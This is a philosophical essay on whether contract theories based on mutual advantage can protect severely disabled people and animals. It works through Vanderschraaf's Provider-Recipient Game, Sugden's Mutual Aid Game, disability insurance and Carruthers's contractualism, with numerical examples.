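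It is less clear what Hartley's approach would give Clara. She needs far more than the lowest-paid worker does, so income is a poor measure of how well off she is. If she becomes the least advantaged member of society, Arrow's problem returns. Lim also worries about free-riders. A healthy man who lives off others and refuses to help them can still recognise and respond to people, so he meets Hartley's requirement as easily as Clara does.

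Lister's distinction between people unable to contribute and people unwilling to do so offers an answer to this second problem. Engagement could decide who belongs to the society, while unwillingness to help could reduce what a member may claim. The free-rider would then lose part of his share and Clara would not. But someone who never responded to other people would still be outside the society, and Hartley allows that some animals may be inside it.

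### What Lister's version gives her

Lister bases fair sharing on a relationship between equals that requires people to reciprocate only if they can, so the man with the spinal injury has the same claim to the benefits of cooperation as any other citizen. Lister adds that society must pay for the services the man needs to take part in public life, because he would otherwise depend on the goodwill of particular people and might come under their control.

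The injured man does better under Lister's view than under Stark's, because his claim no longer rests on need alone. But Clara cannot take part in the relationship on which Lister bases justice. He accepts that beings wholly incapable of a sense of justice are not owed justice, unless perhaps they once had this capacity or will later have it. We must still not cause Clara pointless suffering, but Lister calls this a duty of humanity, not of justice. Her position is then close to that of Hume's weak creatures, although Lister excludes her for lacking a sense of justice and Hume excluded them for lacking power.

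Lister does not regard this as a flaw. He thinks that extending justice to too many beings would weaken its demands, and he notes that Nussbaum's more inclusive theory is less egalitarian than Rawls's. He is also willing to set the threshold low. Nussbaum observes that people who cannot grasp abstract principles may still be capable of complex forms of reciprocity, and Lister says that contract theorists can accept this. Many people with intellectual disabilities would then qualify. Clara, though, would qualify only if her smile at her father counted as a form of mutual recognition between equals, which is a very strained use of the idea.

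### Why agreement keeps excluding people

In *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, Cook (2015) argues that this difficulty comes from what makes contract theories attractive, their requirement that each person could accept the rules. This requirement prevents the sacrifice of one person's interests to increase the total well-being of everyone else, which supporters of contract theories say utilitarianism may permit. But if a rule's authority comes from agreement, the theory has no obvious place for people who cannot agree to anything. Replacing Gauthier's self-interested bargainers with fair-minded people does not solve the problem, because fair-minded people also need to understand one another's reasons.

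Cook distinguishes two ways to include the excluded. "Differential inclusion" gives them protection without making them equal parties, as Stark does with her social minimum. Cook thinks including people only because they are needy treats them as inferiors, even if they receive everything they need. "Permissive inclusion" lowers the abilities required to be a party, as Hartley does.

Cook favours the second approach and proposes the ability to share goals. When an adult and a small child put away toys together, each adjusts to what the other is doing, although the child could not describe their plan. They come to rely on each other, and Cook argues that this can create duties between them. If Clara lifts one arm when her sister holds out a sleeve and then waits for the other sleeve, they may share the goal of getting her dressed. On Cook's view, she would then be owed consideration as an equal,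 because she takes part in the kind of relationship that can create duties.

If Clara can't do this, Cook's proposal gives her no such standing. He accepts that it leaves out people in a persistent vegetative state and many animals. Yet Clara would feel hunger and fear whether or not she could help with the sleeve, and these seem better reasons to look after her than her ability to share a goal. A trustee could speak for her in either case. Cook would object that this makes her less than an equal party, but it would protect her without first testing what she can do.

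Beaudry instead thinks that contract theories describe one kind of moral relationship, and that our relationship with people like Clara is closer to that of a guardian or carer. Rawls left room for this when he said that other virtues must complement political justice. But Beaudry recognises that anyone who accepts several kinds of duty needs a principled way to decide between them when they conflict. In the tax example, such a principle would have to determine whether the lowest-paid workers may keep the 3 units they would lose if the government raised taxes to 40 per cent to pay for Clara's care.

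## Do severely disabled people contribute after all?

Many disabled people already contribute as much as anyone else, and others could if workplaces, training and transport suited them. Several philosophers therefore think that contractarians who exclude disabled people have the facts wrong, and that well-informed self-interest would bring these people into the agreement. A contractarian could then protect them without relying on the moral convictions that Rawls builds into his theory. But the hardest people to include are those like Clara, who will never work and needs constant care.

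### When does accommodation pay?

Buchanan's point that people's ability to contribute depends on how a society is organised applies to its buildings too. Eriksson points out that a person who cannot walk is disabled where she has to climb stairs, but not where there are plenty of ramps. Disability theorists call this approach the social model, in contrast to the medical model, which traces a person's limitations to her body or mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised May 2026), almost all writers now accept that both impairments and surroundings play a part.

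The same entry reports that employers have routinely refused disabled people jobs for which they were highly qualified, because the employers thought them incompetent or felt uncomfortable around them. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) cites figures showing that people with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in ordinary jobs as similarly disabled people did in sheltered workshops, which employ disabled people separately from other workers. Ordinary employers may have picked the more productive workers, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Still, disabled people's current earnings will often understate what they can contribute.

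Becker (2005), in *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, builds on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that everyone gains when a person becomes able to cooperate, so society should pay for some accommodation and rehabilitation and expect contributions in return.

Eriksson replies that this is true only when the others gain more than they spend. She cites the philosophers Cudd and Eftekhari (2018) on rehabilitation, where the answer is likely to vary from case to case. The others will also count only the part of a person's output that reaches them. Suppose that training a woman costs 60 units, after which she produces 5 units a year for 20 years and needs 3 a year to live. She produces 100 units in total, but the others receive only 40. Whether they gain depends on what they would have done without the training:

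| Effect on the others over 20 years | They would otherwise support her | They would otherwise give her nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | −60 | −60 |
| What she produces beyond her needs | +40 | +40 |
| Support they no longer have to pay | +60 | 0 |
| **Net result** | **+40** | **−20** |

Training may therefore be a good investment for a state that already pays disability benefits. But a contractarian can't count the savings on benefits until he has shown that self-interested people would pay those benefits.

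Some accommodations place so little burden on others that they pass the test anyway. *Disability and Justice* gives the example of autistic people who find applause or light touching very unpleasant and need others to explain social expectations to them. A manager could give such a worker explicit instructions with almost no effort or expense. But changing the surroundings would not remove the effects of conditions such as fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain and unpredictably reduces a person's energy.

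The test also ignores what an accommodation is worth to the person who needs it. Silvers and Francis describe two wheelchair users in Tennessee who could not reach upstairs courtrooms. Officials jailed one of them when he failed to crawl back up the stairs after a recess, and a neighbour sued the other and won. A lift would have let both men take part in their own cases, but self-interested taxpayers might never have recovered its cost, and the neighbour would have had a reason to oppose it. American law treats a refusal to make reasonable accommodations as discrimination unless they would cause undue hardship, and does not require them to profit everyone else.

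### Would people insure one another?

Becker's social insurance scheme, for people whom rehabilitation cannot help, would give anyone who needed it a dignified standard of care.

Suppose that 1,000 able-bodied people have 100 units each, and each has a 2 per cent risk of a disability that would cost her 50. About 20 of them will become disabled, at a total cost of 1,000 units, so a fund can cover everyone for a premium of 1 unit each. That is exactly each person's expected loss, and a cautious person would pay more to avoid the risk. One common way to represent mild caution is to measure the value of money by its square root. The value of going uninsured is then:

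0.98 × √100 + 0.02 × √50 ≈ 9.941

A certain 98.83 units would have the same value, so each person would pay up to about 1.17 units for insurance.

Now suppose that ten more people, disabled from birth, want to join. For simplicity, assume that each of them also has 100 units. Each is certain to claim 50 units, while each existing member has only a 2 per cent risk of doing so. The fund must now pay 1,500 units, or about 1.49 from each of its 1,010 members. The able-bodied members would rather have no insurance than pay so much. Even if only two people disabled from birth joined, the premium would rise to 1.10, and the others would do better to keep their own fund and pay 1.

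If the able-bodied leave, the remaining ten must pay 50 each, which is the full cost of their care. Economists call this problem adverse selection. People who know they are unlikely to claim leave a shared fund, which raises the premium for those who remain.

The others would welcome the ten if nobody knew who was disabled. Each of the 1,010 people would then face a risk of about 3 per cent and, by the same square-root measure, would pay up to 1.73 units for cover, so they would all gladly pay the price of 1.49. The fund and its price are the same as before, but the members no longer know whether they are among those who will certainly need it.

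A Rawlsian such as Stark can put people in this position because she thinks they ought to choose fairly. But healthy people in real life know they were not born disabled, and a contractarian may not appeal to fairness to make them ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a contractualist could defend equal premiums by arguing that nobody could reasonably reject them. But it adds that she would then have to explain why people should not also share the cost of every other kind of bad luck.

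Expectant parents, however, really do not know whether their child will be disabled, and they might buy insurance to pay for the child's care. This would protect many children whom Becker's scheme cannot reach. But the parents would buy it because they expected to love the child, and Gauthier's bargainers set such affection aside. The insurance would also not cover children whose parents had not bought it, and a reliable prenatal test would bring back adverse selection.

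Becker defends relying on self-interest in a comment on Nussbaum that Silvers and Francis discuss. He observes that people may hold irreconcilable views about the good life, and that self-interest is what they have most widely in common. Silvers and Francis agree that prudence may lead people to provide for disability, but they share Nussbaum's worry that prudence is too uncertain a basis for protecting vulnerable people.

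### Can trust count as a contribution?

Silvers and Francis argue that it is a mistake to think of the social contract as a bargain. Bargainers need to put their case and offer something in return, and some disabled people can do neither. But Silvers and Francis think everyone can trust others, except people in deep comas or persistent vegetative states. The philosopher Annette Baier describes trusting someone as accepting her power over something one cares about, confident that she will not use it to do harm. Small children and many people with severe intellectual disabilities do this.

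Silvers and Francis then argue that trust benefits everyone. People who distrust one another have to negotiate detailed rules and pay to enforce them, while those who trust one another can avoid much of this expense. Trust also grows when people see others keep commitments to someone who could neither reward nor punish them. Silvers and Francis call the resulting benefit indirect reciprocity, because it comes from third parties rather than from the person helped.

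Suppose Clara's father pays a shopkeeper in advance for her lunches. Clara could not tell anyone if the shopkeeper kept the money and gave her nothing. When his other customers learn that he has fed her properly for years, they become more willing to pay him in advance. He gains business, and they don't have to check up on him. Clara has made this possible by relying on him when she had no way to protect herself.

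The argument is attractive because it makes her weakness the source of her contribution. Silvers and Francis support it with research by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who reports that people who see others cooperating contribute to public goods even without material incentives. But that research is about people who see others do their fair share, and it does not show how much people learn from seeing someone treat a powerless person well.

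Eriksson doubts that the benefit would cover the cost of care. People don't need to be disabled to trust others, and disabled people, like everyone else, vary in how trusting they are. The shopkeeper could also prove his honesty by returning a lost purse. And if taxes paid for Clara's lunches, her neighbours would learn little from them about any one taxpayer's character.

Beaudry considers this the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities, but he thinks it conflates two kinds of trust. Clara trusts her carer to want what is good for her, whereas a customer may only need to predict that the shopkeeper will deliver the goods. If the shopkeeper cheated only people who could never find out, careful customers could safely keep dealing with him and leave Clara to be cheated.

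Silvers and Francis could answer that a society does better when people trust one another in the fuller sense. They deny that contract theory must assume selfish parties, and people who already care about others may well value that kind of society. But they would then be giving up the assumption of selfishness, which made the exclusion hard to avoid. Beaudry thinks that concern for vulnerable people is worth promoting, but that calling it contractual may hide its importance when it conflicts with the demand for reciprocity.

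### Love, jobs and lessons

Clara might contribute through affection, since her father gains something he values when she smiles at him. Eriksson thinks it would be disturbing to make a person's food depend on this. Some people are not affectionate, and others live among people whom nobody could love. The arrangement would also leave the dependent person open to abuse, because she would have to keep her carer feeling loved to survive, while he could mistreat her without losing his share.

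Beaudry examines other benefits that disabled people might bring to a society. Caring for them creates jobs, encourages doctors and engineers to develop institutions and technology that others will need later, and teaches healthy people about their own vulnerability. A self-interested taxpayer could reply that he would rather pay for something he wants than for someone else's care. Beaudry observes that a society interested only in jobs could employ the carers to make yoga mats instead. The medical benefits may be real, but Clara's place would be safe only until researchers found another way to produce them. Anyone who thinks care is a better use of labour than making yoga mats is probably already concerned about the person receiving it.

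### Is it enough to obey the law?

If these benefits are too small or too uncertain, a contractarian could require a smaller contribution. In 2007 the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni argued that citizens owe one another distributive justice because they jointly uphold the state, for instance by paying taxes and obeying the law. Eriksson considers the possibility that obeying the law is enough by itself. Clara would then qualify along with everyone else, because she has never broken a law.

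But her neighbours gain nothing from this, because she could not have robbed them anyway. Eriksson notes that Vanderschraaf himself makes this point, although he wants to include the vulnerable. Clara's good behaviour would count as a contribution under the new definition, but it would not give anyone a reason to feed her.

Sisson and DeNicolo proposed a similar definition in 2014, on which people contribute by leaving others in peace to pursue whatever they can achieve for themselves. They accept that this gives nobody a right to a share of resources. In return, Clara would be left in peace too, but she would starve if everyone left her alone. Eriksson reports that Sisson and DeNicolo still argue that severely disabled people should receive some share, though not an equal one. She adds that their reasons do not seem to come from mutual advantage.

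### What does the contract offer carers?

The people who look after those like Clara plainly contribute, and Becker's argument would bring all of them into the agreement. Eva Kittay, the philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe disabilities, thinks they would still have a poor place in it. She criticises liberal theories for describing a nation as an association of free and independent equals, when everyone depends on others at some time and someone has to care for them.

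A carer's bargaining power depends on who needs her work. A nurse who helps injured builders return to work can ask for good pay, because their employers lose money while they are away. If Clara's mother stopped caring for her, those employers would lose nothing. If the mother worked ten hours a day, seven of them caring for Clara, only the other three would give her bargaining power.

Her needs also grow with Clara's. If she falls ill, she has to find someone to replace her at home, whereas another worker would lose only his wages. The others might help if they wanted her labour enough, but it would no longer be worthwhile to them once the help cost more than her three hours brought in.

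### Who is still left out?

Many disabled people have a place in the agreement once contractors count abilities correctly. Eriksson mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking, who made great contributions to his field despite a severe physical disability. People whose disability can be accommodated cheaply would also have a place, as would those whose training repays its cost to others and those who become disabled after joining an insurance scheme. The agreement still leaves out people who need more than they can ever give in any area of life, pose no threat, and have a condition that is recognisable before they have paid for insurance.

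Others do have to be able to recognise the condition. Eriksson thinks that if they could not, they would have to choose between sharing with everyone and sharing with no one, and would have good reasons not to choose the second. The same uncertainty can protect a young child. Suppose the others will lose 30 units by looking after a disabled baby for some years, and one such baby in five will grow up to bring them 200. They can expect an average of 40 units back from each baby, which is more than they lose, so it is in their interest to look after all five. If doctors then invented a test that identified the one, self-interested people would save 120 units by abandoning the other four.

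Beaudry's *The Disabled Contract* is about people with severe intellectual disabilities, whom he considers a harder case than the groups in Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract*. Those who excluded native peoples as incapable made false claims that evidence can correct, but some people with severe intellectual disabilities may really lack the abilities a contractor needs. Beaudry suspects that philosophers look for a contribution from these people because they already care about them, as with the attempts to extend Rawls's theory.

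Beaudry still sees a political reason to keep the arguments about contribution. People tend to feel more strongly bound to repair harm their society has caused than to help someone in need. This sense of obligation could help get a lift installed in a courthouse, but it would do less for Clara, because most of what she needs is care that no change to her surroundings could replace.

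## Can self-interested people sustain a practice of helping those who never give back?

Clara gives others little in return for her care, so a contractarian who wants to protect her needs another reason for people to help her. Vanderschraaf looks for this reason in how others would treat someone who refused to help. If everyone would stop cooperating with a man who let Clara go hungry, it is in his interest to feed her, even though she can do nothing for him. He uses a model called the Provider-Recipient Game to show that such a practice can sustain itself. His critics mostly accept this result, but they doubt that self-interested people would choose the practice.

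### The Provider-Recipient Game

As Eriksson describes the game, members of a community meet in pairs over many rounds, with a different partner each time. Chance decides who plays which role. A provider produces a good and offers her partner a share of it. If the partner is active, he can reject the offer and destroy the good, which makes this an ultimatum game. If he is inactive, he can do nothing, and the provider acts as the divider in a dictator game. Nearly everyone is inactive at some time. Vanderschraaf includes this role because all people are vulnerable at times and some are vulnerable all their lives.

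In a single round, a self-interested provider would keep everything when her partner was inactive. Vanderschraaf prevents this with a rule based on past conduct. Anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty, and everyone else is innocent. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one. Someone who is always inactive never makes an offer, so she stays innocent. A provider who gives her nothing therefore becomes guilty and can expect punishment from later partners.

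A simplified version, in which every pair contains exactly one provider, shows when the threat is strong enough. Let a whole good be worth 1 to whoever has it and half a good be worth v. A member who follows the rule gets half a good in every round, whatever her role. If she keeps a whole good that she should have shared, she gains 1 − v at once but is guilty from then on. After that she gets something only when she provides for an inactive partner, who cannot reject her offer, and she may as well keep it all. Suppose this happens in a proportion x of rounds, and the game continues after each round with probability d. Cheating does not pay if:

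1 − v ≤ d(v − x)/(1 − d)

This simplifies to 1 − v ≤ d(1 − x). If the value of a good rises with the square root of its size, as in the earlier insurance example, v is about 0.71. If x is also 0.1, the rule is stable when the chance of another round is at least about one third.

Eriksson reports that, when roles change in this way, every member does better if providers share with everyone than if they share only with active recipients. The gain is a form of insurance. Suppose a member is once a provider with an inactive partner and once inactive herself. If people share with everyone, she gets half a good each time, for a total value of about 1.41. If they share only with active recipients, she gets a whole good once and nothing the other time, for a total value of 1. She receives the same amount of goods in both cases, but sharing with everyone ensures that she gets something each time.

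Vanderschraaf also considers a member who gets a much worse deal because all her partners are inactive whenever she is a provider. She still gains from sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. Eriksson gives this figure without the utility function behind it, but it equals 1 − √½, which fits the square-root measure. If she is inactive for a proportion p of rounds and a provider in the rest, sharing with everyone is worth √½ to her in every round, while sharing only with active recipients is worth 1 − p on average. She prefers sharing with everyone when √½ is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 0.2929. If twice as much were always worth twice as much to her, she would have to be inactive more than half the time.

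Over a life of eighty years, 0.2929 of the time is about 23 years, which childhood, illness and old age could easily account for. But a self-interested woman of thirty is past childhood and would have to expect almost 15 inactive years in the next fifty.

### The workers' collection

Sugden's Mutual Aid Game is a simpler model of how such a practice works. It is based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick or badly injured to work, the others in his group took up a voluntary collection for him.

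Suppose the group has n members, of whom m can never contribute. In each period, one member chosen at random is sick. Every able member who is well can then contribute c, and each contribution is worth b to the sick member. After each period, the game continues with probability d.

All members start in good standing, and those who can pay do so whenever the sick member is in good standing. A worker who misses a required payment loses her good standing until she next makes one. Members who can never pay always keep their good standing, and this is the only change needed to include them.

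An able worker who skips a payment saves c, but she risks falling sick before she can restore her standing. Let L be her expected loss from starting a period out of good standing. With probability 1/n she is sick in that period. She then misses payments from the n − m − 1 other able workers, and is still out of good standing if there is another period. If she is well, she pays like everyone else, regains her standing and loses nothing. Therefore:

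L = (1/n)[(n − m − 1)b + dL]

L = (n − m − 1)b/(n − d)

The loss can begin only in the next period, which comes with probability d. She therefore has no reason to skip the payment if c is at most dL:

c ≤ d(n − m − 1)b/(n − d)

With ten members, two of whom can never pay, and a continuation probability of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.69b, so each payment must be worth at least about 1.44 times as much to the sick member as it costs the giver. This seems realistic, since money matters more to someone who has lost his wages.

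Sugden's workers punish a cheat by keeping their money, which costs them nothing. In Vanderschraaf's game, active recipients have to reject a guilty provider's offer and lose their own share. As Eriksson describes the rule, only a low offer makes someone guilty, so a recipient could accept a guilty provider's generous offer without being punished. Experiments have found that some people will pay to punish on behalf of others, but self-interested people would not. The rule is still an equilibrium, because nobody has to reject an offer while everyone follows it. But if someone did cheat, the threat to reject offers would be hard to believe. Sugden's version avoids this problem and still protects members who can never pay.

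### Excluding the vulnerable is also stable

Now suppose the workers collect only for those who can pay. When one of the other two is sick, nobody gives anything. A worker who has lost her good standing cannot restore it in such a period, because there is no payment to make. The condition for stability becomes:

c ≤ d(n − m − 1)b/(n − d(m + 1))

In the same example, each payment now has to be worth only about 1.16 times what it costs. So wherever the practice of helping everyone is stable, the practice of helping only the able is stable too. If each payment is worth twice its cost, the average gains per period are as follows:

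| Practice | Each able worker gains | Each member who can never pay gains |
|---|---|---|
| No collection | 0 | 0 |
| Collect for everyone | 0.5c | 1.6c |
| Collect only for those who can pay | 0.7c | 0 |

An able worker is sick in one period out of ten, and in that period she receives seven payments. If the group collects for everyone, she pays in the other nine periods. If it excludes the two who can never pay, she pays in only seven, which saves her an average of 0.2c a period. The game lasts ten periods on average at this continuation probability, so exclusion saves her about 2c in all.

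No worker gains by being the only one to depart from either practice. If the group collects for everyone, a worker who refuses to help one of the two saves c but can expect to lose about 1.4c. If the group excludes them, a worker who helps one of them gives up c and gets nothing back. But each of the eight able workers would gain if they all agreed to stop helping the two, and none would gain if they all agreed to start.

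The model proves that self-interested people can sustain a practice of helping everyone, but it does not show that self-interest would lead them to adopt one. Once established, an inclusive practice might last a long time. Someone who wanted to end it would have to persuade the others to stop at the same time, and a gain of 0.2c a period may not be worth the effort or the risk of stopping too soon.

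### Why would the able members include her?

Eriksson's main criticism is that the figure of 0.2929 is the answer to a less important question: how often an able person must be inactive herself to benefit from sharing with the inactive people she meets. But the Vulnerability Objection is about people who are inactive nearly all the time. Able members could share with one another in sickness and exclude only those whom everyone can recognise as permanently inactive, so that the same goods would be shared among fewer people.

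Suppose Clara is one of the recipients in Vanderschraaf's game. An able member who meets Clara as a provider once every twenty rounds gives up half a good each time. By the square-root measure, the provider loses about 0.29 at each meeting, or about 0.015 a round on average. The loss is small, but she gets nothing in return, because she will never be in Clara's position. Sharing with a man who has broken his leg is different, because she may break her own leg and need the same help.

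Vanderschraaf requires only that contributors be better off than if nobody complied. Able workers who help everyone gain 0.5c a period, so the practice meets this condition. It fails Eriksson's stricter test, which compares this gain with the 0.7c the able could get from their best available deal. The others could punish anyone who refused to help Clara, but Vanderschraaf does not explain why they would set up this system when they would all do better without it.

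Her argument is decisive against a theory like Gauthier's, in which the parties compare all possible agreements before choosing one. It is less clearly so against a theory of conventions, because people usually inherit conventions rather than choosing them all at once. Eriksson explains that Vanderschraaf calls a convention arbitrary when people have more than one stable option, even if they strongly prefer one of the others. Helping everyone can be a convention in this sense even though every able worker would prefer to exclude the two.

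The theory must also explain how such a convention could begin. Sugden thinks practices of mutual aid probably grow out of tacit agreements between pairs of self-interested people, such as two farmers who help with each other's harvest. No self-interested person would make such an agreement with someone who could never help in return. He therefore denies that the relationship between the able and the vulnerable is mutually advantageous, even in a game where everyone has a selfish reason to keep helping.

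But Sugden does not conclude that such practices are unlikely. Workers who are used to the rule that everyone who is not sick should contribute can easily come to understand it as applying only to those who are able to. They may also think it inhumane to refuse vital help to someone who cannot contribute through no fault of her own. In either case, something other than self-interest leads them to include her, and self-interest then helps to keep her included.

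Sugden also explains how such a practice could become a moral obligation. People resent someone who deliberately frustrates an expectation they had good reason to hold, and others who follow the same practice sympathise with them. The two members who cannot pay would resent a worker who refused to help them. His able colleagues would have little selfish reason to share this resentment, because refusing only those two does not harm them. The obligation to the vulnerable therefore seems to depend more on sympathy than the workers' obligations to one another do, which fits Sugden's view that it is an obligation of humanity.

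### Does the model assume what it should prove?

Vanderschraaf includes the vulnerable by dropping the Contribution Requirement and asking people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson argues that this introduces a moral assumption from outside the theory. It seems fair that nobody punishes a person for failing to do what she could not do, but the able members would gain by leaving her out.

The criticism is awkward for Vanderschraaf because he makes a similar complaint about Gauthier. He argues that Gauthier gives the parties something like natural property rights before they bargain, so Gauthier's theory is no longer purely about mutual advantage. In Vanderschraaf's view, such rights should be part of what people gain by cooperating. By the same standard, he should not assume that the able will treat innocent but unproductive people as though they had contributed.

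He could answer that the Contribution Requirement is also an extra assumption, because people can punish cheats whether or not they help those who cannot contribute. The model supports this, but it does not settle whether to help them, and a theory based on advantage would presumably decide that by looking at who gains.

Vanderschraaf tries to choose among the many stable arrangements with his Baseline Consistency condition, which allows only agreements that people would not have to renegotiate if the cooperative surplus changed in size. Eriksson says that equal sharing passes this test, but so do other arrangements. Vanderschraaf claims only that rational people can agree to share equally, not that they will. Eriksson also doubts that the condition is as morally neutral as he thinks, since some people believe that claims of justice arise only below a certain level of welfare. Sugden complains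 that Vanderschraaf hardly explains why arrangements that fail the test are not genuinely just.

Without the Contribution Requirement, it is also hard to say where membership should stop. Vanderschraaf himself concluded in 2011 that the real danger was that his theory might include too much, since people might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. Self-interest does limit how many non-contributors a practice can support. The table shows how much each payment must be worth in a group of ten, as more of its members become unable to pay:

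| Members who can never pay | Value of b needed to help everyone | Value of b needed to help only the able | Saved by each able worker per period through exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12c | 1.12c | 0 |
| 1 | 1.26c | 1.14c | 0.1c |
| 2 | 1.44c | 1.16c | 0.2c |
| 3 | 1.69c | 1.19c | 0.3c |
| 4 | 2.02c | 1.22c | 0.4c |

If each payment is worth twice its cost, the practice can support three such members but not four. With four, each able worker would still be 0.1c a period better off than with no collection, but could do better still by skipping payments while the others kept paying, so the practice would break down. In this model, then, whether the group can protect one member depends on how many others need the same protection.

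How much the model assumes also depends on what its members want. Eriksson describes them as purely self-interested, but *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* points out that Vanderschraaf's definition of the theory does "not presuppose that the members of society have only egoistic preferences", and so allows for altruism and concern for the community. An able worker who cared enough about the two to give up 0.2c a period would prefer to help everyone, and Eriksson's objection would not apply to her. But she would then include them because she cared about them, and the punishments would matter mainly for colleagues who did not.

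### Is a possibility proof enough?

Van Schoelandt helps explain why the two sides disagree about what the model achieves. He distinguishes three complaints that people often group together as the Vulnerability Objection: that justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it protects them only if circumstances are favourable, and that it probably will not protect them.

To refute the claim that self-interested people cannot sustain protection of the vulnerable, Vanderschraaf needs only one example in which they protect them and have reason to continue. The Provider-Recipient Game and Sugden's collection are both examples. A society based on mutual advantage therefore need not abandon people who cannot contribute.

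The complaint that protection is merely contingent is harder to answer. Van Schoelandt concedes that the theory cannot guarantee protection, so its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. They can point out that no theory ensures people will behave well. But critics want to know what people owe the vulnerable, as well as what they will do for them. A Kantian contractualist can say that a society wrongs Clara by abandoning her, even if everyone else gains. Someone who bases justice on existing conventions cannot call that society unjust to Clara without adding some other standard.

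*The silver bullet* (2022), by Jeppe von Platz, makes a stronger form of this objection. According to the abstract on PhilPapers, he accepts that the Provider-Recipient Game shows that mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable in some situations, but he thinks answering the objection requires equal basic concern for vulnerable and non-vulnerable people in every relevant situation.

Suppose the group's collection can support three members who cannot pay, and then an accident leaves a fourth unable to work. The first three need help as much as before, but self-interested workers no longer have reason to keep the practice going. Someone who believes in equal concern will think the three still have just as strong a claim to help. Neither this example nor von Platz's objection gives a self-interested worker a reason to pay, but both show that a possible equilibrium falls far short of what most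 people mean by justice.

According to the published description of *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf's theory gives a good account of why justice requires protecting the most vulnerable members of society. Sugden reads the theory as allowing, but not requiring, rules that protect them. The formal model supports Sugden's reading, since a society that excludes the vulnerable can be just as stable as one that protects them.

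In his 2021 reply to Sugden, Vanderschraaf considered how his account of justice might include Hume's laws of humanity. This would give the vulnerable protection that does not depend on what they can offer. But if people follow these laws out of sympathy, his theory would no longer rest on mutual advantage alone, and Eriksson's complaint about imported moral assumptions would apply to it again.

He also called his project mainly explanatory, according to Eriksson. An explanatory theory can try to explain why some societies include the vulnerable and others do not, without having to prove that rational people will always include them. Van Schoelandt notes that Vanderschraaf considers mutual advantage especially good at explaining the complexity and variety of real systems of justice. Eriksson finds this approach promising, and suggests that humans may have evolved a general tendency to share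 because working out who was permanently disabled and who was only ill for a while was not worth the effort.

In the group of ten, this explanation would work if each worker lost more by sorting people than the 0.2c a period that exclusion would save. But Eriksson also says that it is usually rather easy today to tell who has a permanent and severe disability. So her explanation may show why people feel they should share with Clara without giving a self-interested person who can recognise Clara's condition any reason to act on that feeling. In a later Swedish article, Eriksson (2024) still held that none of the replies to the Vulnerability Objection solves the problem.

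The remaining complaint, that mutual advantage will probably fail the vulnerable, is partly factual. Van Schoelandt thinks it should lead to research on what makes inclusion more or less likely, and on how societies create vulnerability or help people to cooperate. In the collection, inclusion is easier to sustain when help benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the giver, when people expect to stay together for a long time, and when few members are permanently unable to contribute. Most of these conditions also make the exclusive practice easier to sustain. Not knowing who will never contribute would give the able a selfish reason to prefer inclusion, as in the earlier example of the five babies.

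## Can animals gain protection from an agreement among humans?

Animals are a harder case for mutual-advantage contractarianism than disabled people. An able person may have an accident or a disabled child, so she has some selfish reason to care how society treats disability, but she cannot become a nonhuman animal. Animals also cannot negotiate, and humans can take by force most of what animals provide. What an agreement among humans could do for an animal also depends on the animal's relationship to humans. A pet dog has an owner who loves it, a broiler chicken has an owner who will kill it for meat, and a wild fish has no owner.

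### All humans in, all animals out

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that a moral contract protects every human being and gives no animal moral standing. He works with the contractualism of Rawls and Scanlon, not Gauthier's theory, but he thinks the exclusion of animals follows from the very idea of a contract. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992), he describes morality as the rules that rational agents would choose for dealing with one another. He assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent. Rawls's parties choose with their own interests in mind and know that they are rational agents, so they have no reason to give rights to beings that are not.

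Scanlon's parties also know their own tastes and concerns. On his view, moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone wanted to reach agreement. Carruthers argues that an animal lover's concern for dogs is not enough to reject a rule that lets people mistreat them, because other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, have sex or worship. If deep concern were enough to reject a rule, hardly any rule would survive.

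Carruthers still thinks people can have duties regarding animals, but owed to other people. He compares an animal to a beautiful old building, which its owner may have a duty to preserve for the sake of the people who care about it. In the same way, someone who beats a dog in the street wrongs the onlookers who love dogs. Carruthers recognises that this does little to protect a cat that someone tortures at home. It also permits painful factory farming, because a farmer can tell upset animal lovers not to think about it. He therefore adds an argument like Kant's, that someone who hurts animals for trivial reasons may be just as indifferent to people, so the parties to the agreement would want everyone to develop sympathy.

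Babies, senile people and people like Clara are not rational agents either, and Carruthers needs a reason to include them. His main reason, as David Boonin-Vail explains in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), is a slippery slope argument. The line between humans and other animals is sharp, but there is no sharp line between people who are barely rational agents and those who fall just short. Unscrupulous people could abuse a rule that protected only rational agents, for instance by denying rights to anyone they considered deviant or stupid.

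Carruthers also thinks that most people love their infants and elderly relatives too much to live with a rule that denied them moral standing. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, he adds that someone who learned to ignore her sympathy for inconvenient babies might become a "moral monster" who could ignore it for anyone, whereas a butcher can still be a good father.

These reasons may cover fewer people than Carruthers hopes. A society that feared abuse could draw its line far below any doubtful case, protecting everyone who might be rational while still leaving out Clara. Carruthers considers the objection that many communities have allowed people to kill infants and the old without the consequences he predicts. He replies that these communities relied on traditional beliefs that are no longer an option for us, and that they lived so close to starvation that everyone might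 otherwise have died.

Boonin-Vail accepts Carruthers's arguments for the sake of discussion and asks why they don't give animals the same kind of standing as Clara. Carruthers denies that a contractualist can distinguish between Clara having moral standing and the parties only pretending she has it because it is safer for them if everyone believes it. If the parties have reason to accept a rule that gives Clara standing, then she has it. But on his account they also have reason to encourage a sympathy that leads people to help animals for the animals' own sake, so by the same test animals have standing too.

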